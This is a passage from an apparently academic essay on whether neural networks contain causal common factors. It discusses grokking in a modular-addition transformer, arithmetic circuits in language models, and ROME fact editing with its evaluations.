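Nearness can group inputs that must stay apart. The Eiffel Tower and the Sacré Coeur are both landmarks in Paris, so prompts about them should have similar vectors. But if an experimenter changes only the location of the tower, the Sacré Coeur should stay where it is. Suppose a network represents prompts by three numbers, of which the first marks the tower, the second marks Paris and the third depends on the wording:

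| Prompt | Vector | Distance from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | (1, 1, 2) | 2 |
| The Sacré Coeur is in | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

The first prompt is closer to the Sacré Coeur prompt than to its own rewording. A process that treated everything within a distance of 2 of the first prompt alike would place both landmarks in Berlin. A region with a different centre or shape could separate the two landmarks, but requiring nearness doesn't guarantee that the network uses one.

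Of the 16 propositions Network A was trained on, "Cats have paws" has the code closest to that of "Cats have scales". The two codes differ in two digits, while every other training code differs from that of "Cats have scales" in at least four. "Cats have paws" is true, so a network that copied the output for the nearest training input would also classify "Cats have scales" as true. Network A classified it as false, because training had taught it which differences between inputs mattered, and the distances between codes don't show this. An embedding layer also learns from training, so its distances should be more informative than those between these hand-made codes, but distance alone still gives every difference the same importance.

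Besides nearness, Budding's case needs interventions to show that a shared factor exists. Nearness helps explain why an edit might carry over to rewordings, but not why it should leave answers about other landmarks unchanged.

### A shared direction

Another way to reply to Davies is to keep his demand for an exact shared property but look for it in the input that the patterns give the next unit. Suppose the pattern for "coffee" is (1, 0.3, 0) in one context and (1, −0.2, 0.5) in another, a distance of about 0.71. If the next unit multiplies the first number by 2 and ignores the others, it receives 2 from both patterns. It receives only 1 from (0.5, 0.3, 0), even though that pattern is closer to the first coffee pattern, at a distance of 0.5. If the unit becomes active whenever it receives more than 1.5, it will respond to both coffee patterns but not to this third one.

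The shared property is a value along one direction in activation space, and that direction need not line up with any single unit. In the example of the four bald people, no unit is active in all four sentences, but exactly three of the six are active in each. If every active unit has an activation of 1, a later unit that adds up all six receives 3 for each sentence.

The later unit can be a causal common factor even though the weights leading into it are not. The connection from unit 1 affects only "John is bald", so the six incoming connections are a bundle, like List's block of entries for B. The connection leaving the later unit affects all four sentences, so reversing its sign changes all four. Sentences that give the later unit a total of 0 stay the same, since there is nothing to reverse. Specificity is lower if other predicates also produce a total above 0, so the pattern for "is happy"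 must produce a total of 0, or close to it.

Davies's premise that the patterns vary from context to context does not establish his conclusion that the inputs share no property. The patterns can still agree in the one respect that matters to the next step of processing. Their total activation is a physical property that determines what happens next, which is all that syntactic structure requires in Davies's sense. Schröder criticised Davies's notion of a syntactic property as too weak to support the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking uses inner sentences built from reusable symbols. That weakness makes it easier for the network to meet Davies's definition, because a sum of activations can count as syntactic without being a symbol.

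Others had looked for structure inside distributed patterns. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, Smolensky himself tried to build networks whose representations combine according to a syntax and whose processes respond to that syntax. David Chalmers's *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* treats internal structure as the main philosophical commitment of connectionism. On that view, many units together represent a concept, so the internal form of the representation can reflect more of the concept's meaning than a simple symbol could. For example, the pattern for the Eiffel Tower might reflect its city along one direction and its material along another.

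However, shared directions are easy to find. Suppose the pattern for tea is (0.5, 0.3, 0), which has the same second number as the coffee pattern (1, 0.3, 0). A process that read only the second number would group the first kind of coffee with tea and exclude the second kind. If no pattern in a set is a weighted sum of the others, then for every way of dividing the set in two, there is a direction that separates the two groups. In a layer with 4,000 units, this condition can hold for as many as 4,000 prompts. An experimenter with a dozen prompts could therefore find a direction that grouped prompts about the Eiffel Tower with prompts about boiled eggs. She would have to show that the same direction also sorts prompts she did not use to find it, and that the network's own later layers read it.

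### Directions in language models

Some of the work Budding cites gives reason to expect such directions. Grand and colleagues (2022) used semantic projection, which places words along a line in the vector space, to recover people's knowledge of several features of objects from word embeddings. For instance, a line from small to large can order animals by size. Templeton and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features, each a direction in activation space, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The projections show that information is available along a line, but showing that a model uses it there takes an intervention.

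In 2025, Budding judged it difficult to confirm that inputs with similar meanings follow identical pathways through a language model. The evidence for shared processing was indirect and came from experiments in which editing a fact in one wording also changed the outputs for other wordings. A shared direction could explain this result, but so could several partly overlapping paths that the edit happened to change together.

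Budding also suggests that directions may be hard to separate because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The directions then cannot all be at right angles. Suppose a model represents the tower's city along the direction (1, 0) and its material along (0.6, 0.8). Lowering the value along the city direction by 1 lowers the value along the material direction by 0.6. The answers to every prompt about the tower's city might then change as intended, but some answers about its material might change too.

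## A small network that learns modular addition

A direction may sort a dozen prompts by chance, and an experimenter can check this by trying more inputs. For one small network, it is possible to try every input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-block transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. If the sum is below 113, the remainder is the sum, so 20 + 30 gives 50. Otherwise the count starts again from 0, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

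Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other roughly 8,940. At first the network behaved as List would. Its accuracy soon reached 100% on the training pairs but stayed low on the test pairs. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

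### Adding by rotation

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. The embedding layer places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next is *k*/113 of a full turn, and the network stores a position as its cosine and sine. The attention and MLP layers then combine the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, they use the identity

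cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and the matching identity for the sine. Finally, each candidate answer *c* gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network adds up the scores from its circles, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer. This network relied on five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

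Take 100 + 20. At frequency 14, the number 100 lies 1,400/113 of a turn from the start, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 20 lies two full turns and 54/113 from the start. Together they make 98/113 of a turn, which is where 7 lies, because 14 × 7 = 98. So 7 scores 1. But 15 lies at 97/113 and scores 0.998, so frequency 14 barely separates the two candidates. The other frequencies do better:

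| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The table counts all five frequencies equally, which slightly simplifies the real network. Any one frequency alone would put the right answer first, but only by a small margin. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the weight on wrong answers shrinks exponentially as a network uses more frequencies. Networks can use only one frequency, but the researchers rarely found any that did.

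### Keeping and removing the key frequencies

To check that the network used these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues intervened on them and measured the loss. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and 4.73 when the probability is spread evenly over 113 answers. The finished network's average loss was about 0.00000024.

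When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the output scores, the loss fell by 70%, to about 0.00000007. The key frequencies are therefore enough for the task, and what remained of the other components was slightly harmful. This loss is an average over every pair they had held back, so it also limits the loss on each one, whereas an average over a sample couldn't rule out a failure on an untested pair. Even if a single pair accounted for the entire loss, the network would still give that pair's correct answer a probability above 99.9%.

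Removing the key frequencies had the opposite effect, raising the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. This meant removing ten directions from the MLP activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. These follow the same rule as the first, but each uses its own set of three or four frequencies, and removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

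These interventions don't measure coverage, because the algorithm doesn't imply a particular answer when a frequency is missing. It does imply one when all five circles are turned together. If an experimenter turned each circle forward by the angle that represents adding one, the network should give an answer one too high for all 12,769 pairs. Turning only the circle for frequency 35 should not have this effect, because if the frequencies had equal weights, the correct answer would still score 3.6, compared with −0.6 for the answer one higher. The variable to change is therefore the whole set of five frequencies.

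### Memorised sums and a rule in one network

Nanda and colleagues repeated both interventions on copies of the network saved during training. When they removed the key frequencies, they measured the loss on the training pairs, which the network might have memorised.

| Epochs | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls |
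| 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off |

In the first 1,400 epochs, the network learned the training pairs without using the frequencies. Over the next 8,000, its correct answers on those pairs depended more and more on the frequencies. This change didn't show in its behaviour, because it kept answering the training pairs correctly and its loss on the test pairs barely changed. The memorised answers and the rule both contributed to the scores for the same pair, whereas the reader who memorises 50 strings uses either his memory or his rules for any one string.

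During this period, deleting everything except the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy. The rule already worked for new sums, but the memorised material obscured its contribution. The network had much of the causal structure for addition before its answers to the test pairs conformed to the rule, even though conformity is the weakest of Davies's grades.

Test performance improved sharply only in the last phase, as the network lost the memorised material. Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights. Using rotations takes less total weight than memorising thousands of separate answers, so weight decay favours the rotations. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised at once, while those trained on 10% or 20% had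 still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. According to the review, this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples. It is less clear why networks learn to use rotations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts the interventions as strong evidence that the frequencies matter, but says that earlier work had not fully explained their origin.

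### When every output depends on the factor

The dependent set of the rule for addition contains all 12,769 inputs, so there are no other outputs that must stay unchanged, and specificity is 0/0. For a single fact, such as 100 + 20 = 7, the dependent set is one pair, and the other 12,768 lie outside it. The finished network has no frequency used only for this pair. Turning the circles would change the answer for this pair and for all the others, giving a specificity of 0/12,768. That score would be a serious fault in a variable said to carry only this fact, but a variable that carries the general rule should change every answer.

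An experimenter can still test whether the effect is specific to the chosen variable by changing other variables instead of looking at other outputs. Nanda and colleagues deleted each of the remaining frequencies from the output and found that this did not harm performance. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a similar control in networks that add modulo 31, comparing the strongest frequencies with 20 random draws of frequencies per network. It ranks the frequencies using only the first layer's weights, so the experimenter cannot choose them to suit the test results.

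A narrower variable restores specificity, but can make the test too easy to pass. Of the 12,769 pairs, 225 contain the number 7. If an experimenter replaces the embedding vector for 7 with the one for 8, the finished network will treat 7 as 8 in all 225 pairs and answer the other 12,544 as before, so coverage and specificity are both perfect. But replacing the vector amounts to changing the input, so a network that had memorised every sum would get the same scores. Testing a variable this close to the input therefore can't show how the network adds.

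Whether a variable further inside the network looks like a common factor depends on how the experimenter divides it. Each of the five key frequencies contributes to every output, so the set satisfies the condition on parts. Individual neurons (units in the MLP layer) fit the condition less well. Nanda and colleagues found 44 neurons devoted mainly to frequency 14, and McCracken and colleagues showed that neurons of this kind are active for only some of the inputs. The frequency therefore looks like a bundle when divided into neurons, but is a common factor when divided into its cosine and sine directions.

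*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a sharper case, a transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Such networks seem to use all frequencies at once when analysed with the frequencies suited to addition. Only a few frequencies matter once each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. For example, modulo 5, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, or 2. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, which the network can do by rotation. An experimenter who looked only at the original frequencies could wrongly conclude that there was no compact factor.

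Some networks trained on addition also fit the definition less well. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that average the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of adding their angles, often with several imperfect copies of this method in parallel. The average lies close to the centre when the two points are nearly opposite. On a circle of radius 1, its distance from the centre ranges from 1 to about 0.014 for addition modulo 113. Each frequency therefore contributes to every sum, but its signal is strong for some pairs and so weak for others that the network needs other frequencies to get the answer.

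The reliance on a few frequencies recurs across designs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that, for addition modulo 97, five frequencies held 98.5% of the embeddings' energy (their summed squares) in a transformer and about 75% in two simpler networks. These figures describe what the embeddings contain and come from one training run per design.

### Arithmetic in language models

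Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and they may not learn a single rule for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, and described what they found as a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb that each apply to part of the problem. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons raise its score.

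In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to heuristics of this kind. They then switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. Each group of neurons therefore has some specificity but only partial coverage, because several heuristics support each answer and the rest can compensate. The model may have a common factor for "results between 150 and 180" without having one for subtraction. They also saw no change like grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training, the heuristics accumulated gradually and already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

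Later experiments found more order. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. In their example, a model is working on 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activations of its "units" neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. Unlike switching neurons off, this swap implies a specific new answer, so its success rate measures the share of answers the explanation covers. Across three models, the swap produced exactly the intended answer in 7.5% to 68.5% of 200 pairs, depending on the model, the operation and the digit, so even the best result left almost a third of the answers unexplained.

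Baeumel and colleagues tested carrying only in Llama 3 8B. When the new units digits should have produced a carry, the model tended to change the units digit without adding 1 to the tens. They infer that parts of the network outside the digit groups handle carrying. They also suggest that some heuristics are fragments of the digit groups. For example, a neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group.

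Language models may also use rotation to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In tests on 100 pairs of prompts, they found that inserting this simplified representation into GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021, had most of the effect of inserting the full activation. They argue that the models add by rotating these representations, much as the small network does. GPT-J correctly answered only 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, while the small network was right on practically every pair.

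Nikankin and colleagues had attributed arithmetic in models including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B to heuristics. The two accounts could both be true, since a neuron that responds to multiples of 5 could get its input from the circle that repeats every 5 numbers. But failures on unusual problems are evidence against the models having learned a complete rule. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites tests in which models that were good at ordinary addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models use heuristics or structured mechanisms.

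Specificity matters here too, because a language model does much besides addition. Baeumel and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the 100 neurons most important for adding a given digit overlapped by 20% or less with those most important for subtracting it, so changing the addition neurons might leave much of subtraction intact. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found are less specific. In GPT-J, they were almost as important for subtracting 23 from a number as for adding two numbers, so changing them should disturb both operations.

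## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome by editing weights

Nanda and colleagues tested their small network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model. Budding's evidence that a language model can contain causal common factors comes mainly from one experiment on facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model recalls a fact and then rewrote the fact there. They worked on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Both are old and small by the standards of 2026, and Budding describes GPT-J as an early type of language model.

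Meng and colleagues divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In Budding's illustration of their method, the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the relation is location, and the object changes from Paris to Rome.

### Restoring one state at a time

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which compares three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record the activations at every layer and token.
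2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses information about which landmark the prompt concerns.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one state (the vector at one token after one layer) to its value from the clean run. The model then finishes its computation without further changes.

If the right answer becomes more probable again, the restored state carries information that can produce it. The increase in probability is the state's "indirect effect". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399.

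Noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the subject's last token ("Needle" in the example) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. States in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

Meng and colleagues then restored the contributions of the MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers only 1.6. They also restored states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that these states act through the MLP layers above them.

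From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model processes "Needle", its middle MLP layers add learned information about the Space Needle to that token's vector, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

Causal tracing is limited as a test for a common factor. It examines one prompt at a time, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same state for other wordings. A result reported as a single layer is also less precise than it looks, because in practice researchers restore several adjacent layers at once, sometimes ten, as Hase and colleagues explain.

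### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues next tried to change a fact in one MLP layer, which has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the incoming vector into a longer one, which they treat as a key. The second, *W*, multiplies the key to produce a value, which the layer adds to the vector at that token. On this view, the tower's name produces a key, and the layer returns the information it stores about the tower.

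To change the fact, they replace *W* with a new matrix *W*′ that gives the tower's key a new value and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses this formula:

*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

- *k*₁ is the key for the subject, here the Eiffel Tower.
- *v*₁ is the new value, which should make the model answer "Rome".
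- *Wk*₁ is the value that the layer returned before the edit, so *v*₁ − *Wk*₁ is the change required.
- *C* records which keys commonly occur together with which strengths. It is the sum of each key multiplied by its own transpose, estimated from Wikipedia text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ marks a transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying *W*′ by *k*₁ gives exactly *v*₁. For any other key *k*₂, the output changes by *Λ* times (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₂, so it stays the same if that product is 0. Suppose *k*₁ is (1, 0) and *k*₂, the key for the Sacré Coeur, is (0.6, 0.8). An edit that used *k*₁ in place of *C*⁻¹*k*₁ would give the Sacré Coeur 60% of the tower's change. If *C* comes from these two keys, *C*⁻¹*k*₁ is (1, −0.75), and its product with *k*₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the output for the Sacré Coeur doesn't change. A real layer has far more keys than it can separate this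 way, so the formula only minimises the disturbance.

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. It has the same effect as adding a single unit to the layer. The row determines how strongly the unit responds to a key, and the column determines what the unit adds to the output.

The key for the Eiffel Tower varies with the words before it, much as Smolensky's pattern for coffee varies with its context. Meng and colleagues therefore average the key over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens. Words after the name can't affect the key, because these models process text from left to right.

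*v*₁ comes from a search through possible outputs of the layer. The search favours vectors that make "Rome" probable after the chosen prompt. It also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model should still treat the tower as a tower. The search does not require *v*₁ to resemble the values that the model uses for places in Rome.

### What the scores measure

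Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. Each record includes reworded prompts about the same fact and "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the original answer is true. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower could have a neighbourhood prompt about the Sacré Coeur, which is also in Paris. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, and compared ROME with other methods, including two kinds of fine-tuning (further training on the new fact).

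| Model and edit | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

Efficacy measures success only on the prompt that the researchers used to make the edit, which is one member of the dependent set. A network that had memorised every prompt separately could therefore also score 100%. The paraphrase score estimates coverage over rewordings of the prompt, and the neighbourhood score estimates specificity over the inputs where a mistake is most likely.

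Neither estimate is exact, because a paraphrase counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if some other answer is more probable than both. If the edited model gave "Rome" a probability of 2%, "Paris" 1% and "France" 40%, the result would count as a success in the score but not in coverage. The size of the lead gives more information. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. In GPT-J, the leads were 99.4 and 74.1 points.

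The neighbourhood score counts correct answers, although specificity is a matter of whether answers stay the same after an edit. The unedited models already failed on about a fifth of these prompts, so the useful figure is the drop after editing, which was 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. These are net changes, so any answers that the edit happened to correct would offset some that it made wrong.

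The choice of neighbours made the test more sensitive. On an older benchmark that tested an unrelated fact, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of the seven methods. On CounterFact, its neighbourhood score after an edit ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%, depending on the method.

As with the consequences of a fact, it is unclear whether *D* should include the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues report that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which requires a separate edit.

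The two fine-tuning rows come from the same GPT-J as the ROME row, but their scores look like those of different networks. Ordinary fine-tuning moves most of the neighbours along with the subject, as if the model had a single factor for everything in Paris. Fine-tuning with limited weight changes carries over to fewer than half of the rewordings, which is more like changing one of List's entries. So the scores depend on the edit as well as the network, and a low score may only mean that the experimenter chose a poor edit.

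### Budding's case for a common factor

Budding argues that these results largely fit what Davies's account predicts for a causal common factor. Meng and colleagues chose each new value for one prompt, yet the change carried over to nearly all the rewordings and did not affect most neighbours. Budding concludes that the edited MLP module functions as a kind of common factor, and considers the evidence compelling but preliminary.

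The module as a whole is too large to be the factor for one fact, because the model uses the same weights for every subject. A better candidate is the value the layer returns for the tower's key. The layer adds this value to the vector at "Tower" before the model has processed the rest of the question, so every part of the value can affect every later answer about the location. But it can also affect answers about the tower's height or designer.

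The high paraphrase scores are also evidence about the network before the edit, because ROME changes only one matrix and everything that carries "Rome" from there to the answers was already in place. The unedited network must produce similar keys for the tower in different sentences, and its later layers must read the location from the same vector for many wordings. A network with a separate path for each prompt would have neither feature.

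However, part of this sharing comes from the design of transformers, since any two prompts that begin "The Eiffel Tower" produce the same key. Hase and colleagues note that CounterFact's rewordings always keep the subject's exact name, so they don't test other ways of referring to the tower.

Budding also cautions that imperfect scores could mean that some edits miss the common factor, or that common factors in distributed networks lack sharp boundaries. The information might also be spread over several layers, while the edit changes only one. She doubts that machine learning researchers have established when their interventions justify causal conclusions, and suggests using the criteria for interventions that philosophers of causation have developed. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article about her work in her university's magazine, Cursor, she says that one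 could write an entire dissertation on this problem alone.

### Edits that work where the fact is not

If a model recalls a fact at one layer, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found some support for this in their average results. In GPT-2 XL, edits at layer 18 carried over best to rewordings of the fact, and the tracing effect peaked close by, at layer 15.

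Hase and colleagues checked the relation between tracing and editing for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual layer for this model, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Yet tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range where ROME and a related method make their edits.

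Tracing results barely predicted where an edit would succeed. Their correlation with edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Most edits came close to the maximum score, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same result when they measured success on rewordings and neighbours, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where location should matter more. In all these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

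They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. On their interpretation, tracing may still correctly identify where a model's activations carry a fact, but this doesn't establish where to intervene to change the answer. Budding accepts that tracing may therefore fail to find the relevant common factors. The finding also makes successful edits weaker evidence, because an edit can succeed just as well at a layer where the model did not recall the fact.

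### Controlling an answer and producing it

An edit could pass the test without changing the state that produced the original answer. Suppose layers 14 to 18 each add 2 to the score for "Paris" whenever a prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, so "Paris" beats "Rome" by 10. Layer 6 adds nothing to either score. An experimenter then edits layer 6 to add 15 to the score for "Rome" on the same prompts, and "Rome" wins by 5.

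"Rome" now outscores "Paris" by 5 on every prompt about the tower's location, and the network still places the Sacré Coeur in Paris. Coverage and specificity are both 1. The edited part of layer 6 also satisfies the condition on parts, because it affects every output in *D*. But layer 6 did not contribute to the original answer, and the five layers that produced "Paris" still add 10 to its score. The experimenter has therefore created a common factor for the new fact without finding one for the old fact.

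The experimenter should intervene on the layers before changing any weights, to find out which ones produced the answer. Deleting layer 6's output from the original model would leave "Paris" ahead by 10, while deleting the outputs of layers 14 to 18 would remove the lead. She could also replace each layer's output for the tower with its output for the Colosseum. If the model places the Colosseum in Rome through the same five layers, swapping all five should change the tower's answer to "Rome", while swapping layer 6 should do nothing. The swap uses only values that the model produces, so the experimenter can't design one strong enough to override the rest of the network. Swapping just one of the five would still leave "Paris" ahead by 8 to 2, so she would have to test groups of layers too.

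An experiment on truthfulness shows that a specially designed edit can be very misleading. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied Alpaca-7B, whose attention layers contain 1,024 units called heads. Other researchers had chosen the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random ones, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads represent truthfulness.

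They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the random heads now worked about as well as editing the chosen ones, and often nearly as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. Five of the 24 single heads they tried also matched that result. The chosen heads had looked special in the earlier comparison only because the edits to the random heads were poor.

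Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a behaviour depends on the edited location. They mention moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome as an example of the reasoning they criticise, but they tested edits to a model's truthfulness, which may be more widely spread through the network than its information about one monument. Still, ROME also searches for a value that produces the desired answer, so its success is weak evidence for the same reason.

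### Loud facts

If an edit works by overriding other layers, the new fact may affect outputs that the old fact did not. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) reports signs of this in GPT-2 medium, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. After a ROME edit moved the Louvre to Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the Louvre was mentioned before the prompt. The paper calls such associations "loud facts". The edit also increased the model's highest output score, which the paper interprets as a sign that the edit did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome".

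CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts did not reveal this problem because they don't mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore placed the edited statement before each prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome. The Sacré Coeur is in". The correct completion is still "Paris".

| Model | Original neighbourhood score (%) | Score after the edited statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
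| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |

Part of the fall is unrelated to editing. A model that has just read "Rome" is more likely to repeat it, and the unedited models also did worse. But the gap between the edited and unedited models grew from 2 points to 38 in GPT-2 XL, and from 4 to 30 in GPT-J.

The model's specificity is high for prompts that don't mention the Louvre and much lower for those that do, probably because of how the edit works. The layer responds to the key for "Louvre" whatever question follows, so it adds information about Rome to the vector at that token. Attention can then copy this information into answers about something else.

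The neighbourhood score also compares only two possible answers. An edit that made "Vatican" much more probable could leave "Paris" ahead of "Rome" and so not affect the score. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore measured how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed. Putting the edited statement before the neighbourhood prompts made ROME's effect on these probabilities about 22 times as large in GPT-2 XL and five times as large in GPT-J.

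### Editing under realistic conditions

Later evaluations also lowered the coverage figures. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on newer models with seven or eight billion weights. They objected to two common testing practices that make edits look better than they are. Researchers often give the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it produces the rest, which keeps one mistake from leading to another. Researchers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so a model that wrote "Rome" and then contradicted itself could still get full marks.

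Yang and colleagues instead let each model write its own answer and decide when to stop, and used another language model to judge the result. They took the questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited only answers that the model had got wrong. In Llama 2, the six methods succeeded on average in 38.5% of cases, compared with about 96% under the usual procedure. A corrected version of ROME did better than this average:

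| Model | Same question, usual test (%) | Same question, realistic test (%) | Reworded question, realistic test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.5 | 55.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 |

These edits give a model facts it didn't have, so a failure is weak evidence about how it handles facts it already learned. CounterFact is more relevant because its edits replace true statements with false ones. On rewordings from that set, Yang and colleagues found that the corrected ROME succeeded in 42% to 49% of cases under realistic conditions, far below the 96% and 99% in Meng and colleagues' results. The usual procedure gave similar figures, 42% to 47%, so the realistic conditions don't explain the gap. Some of it may come from the change of models, but the scoring also differs. Yang and colleagues scored the answer the model gave, which is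 closer to coverage, while Meng and colleagues checked only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one.

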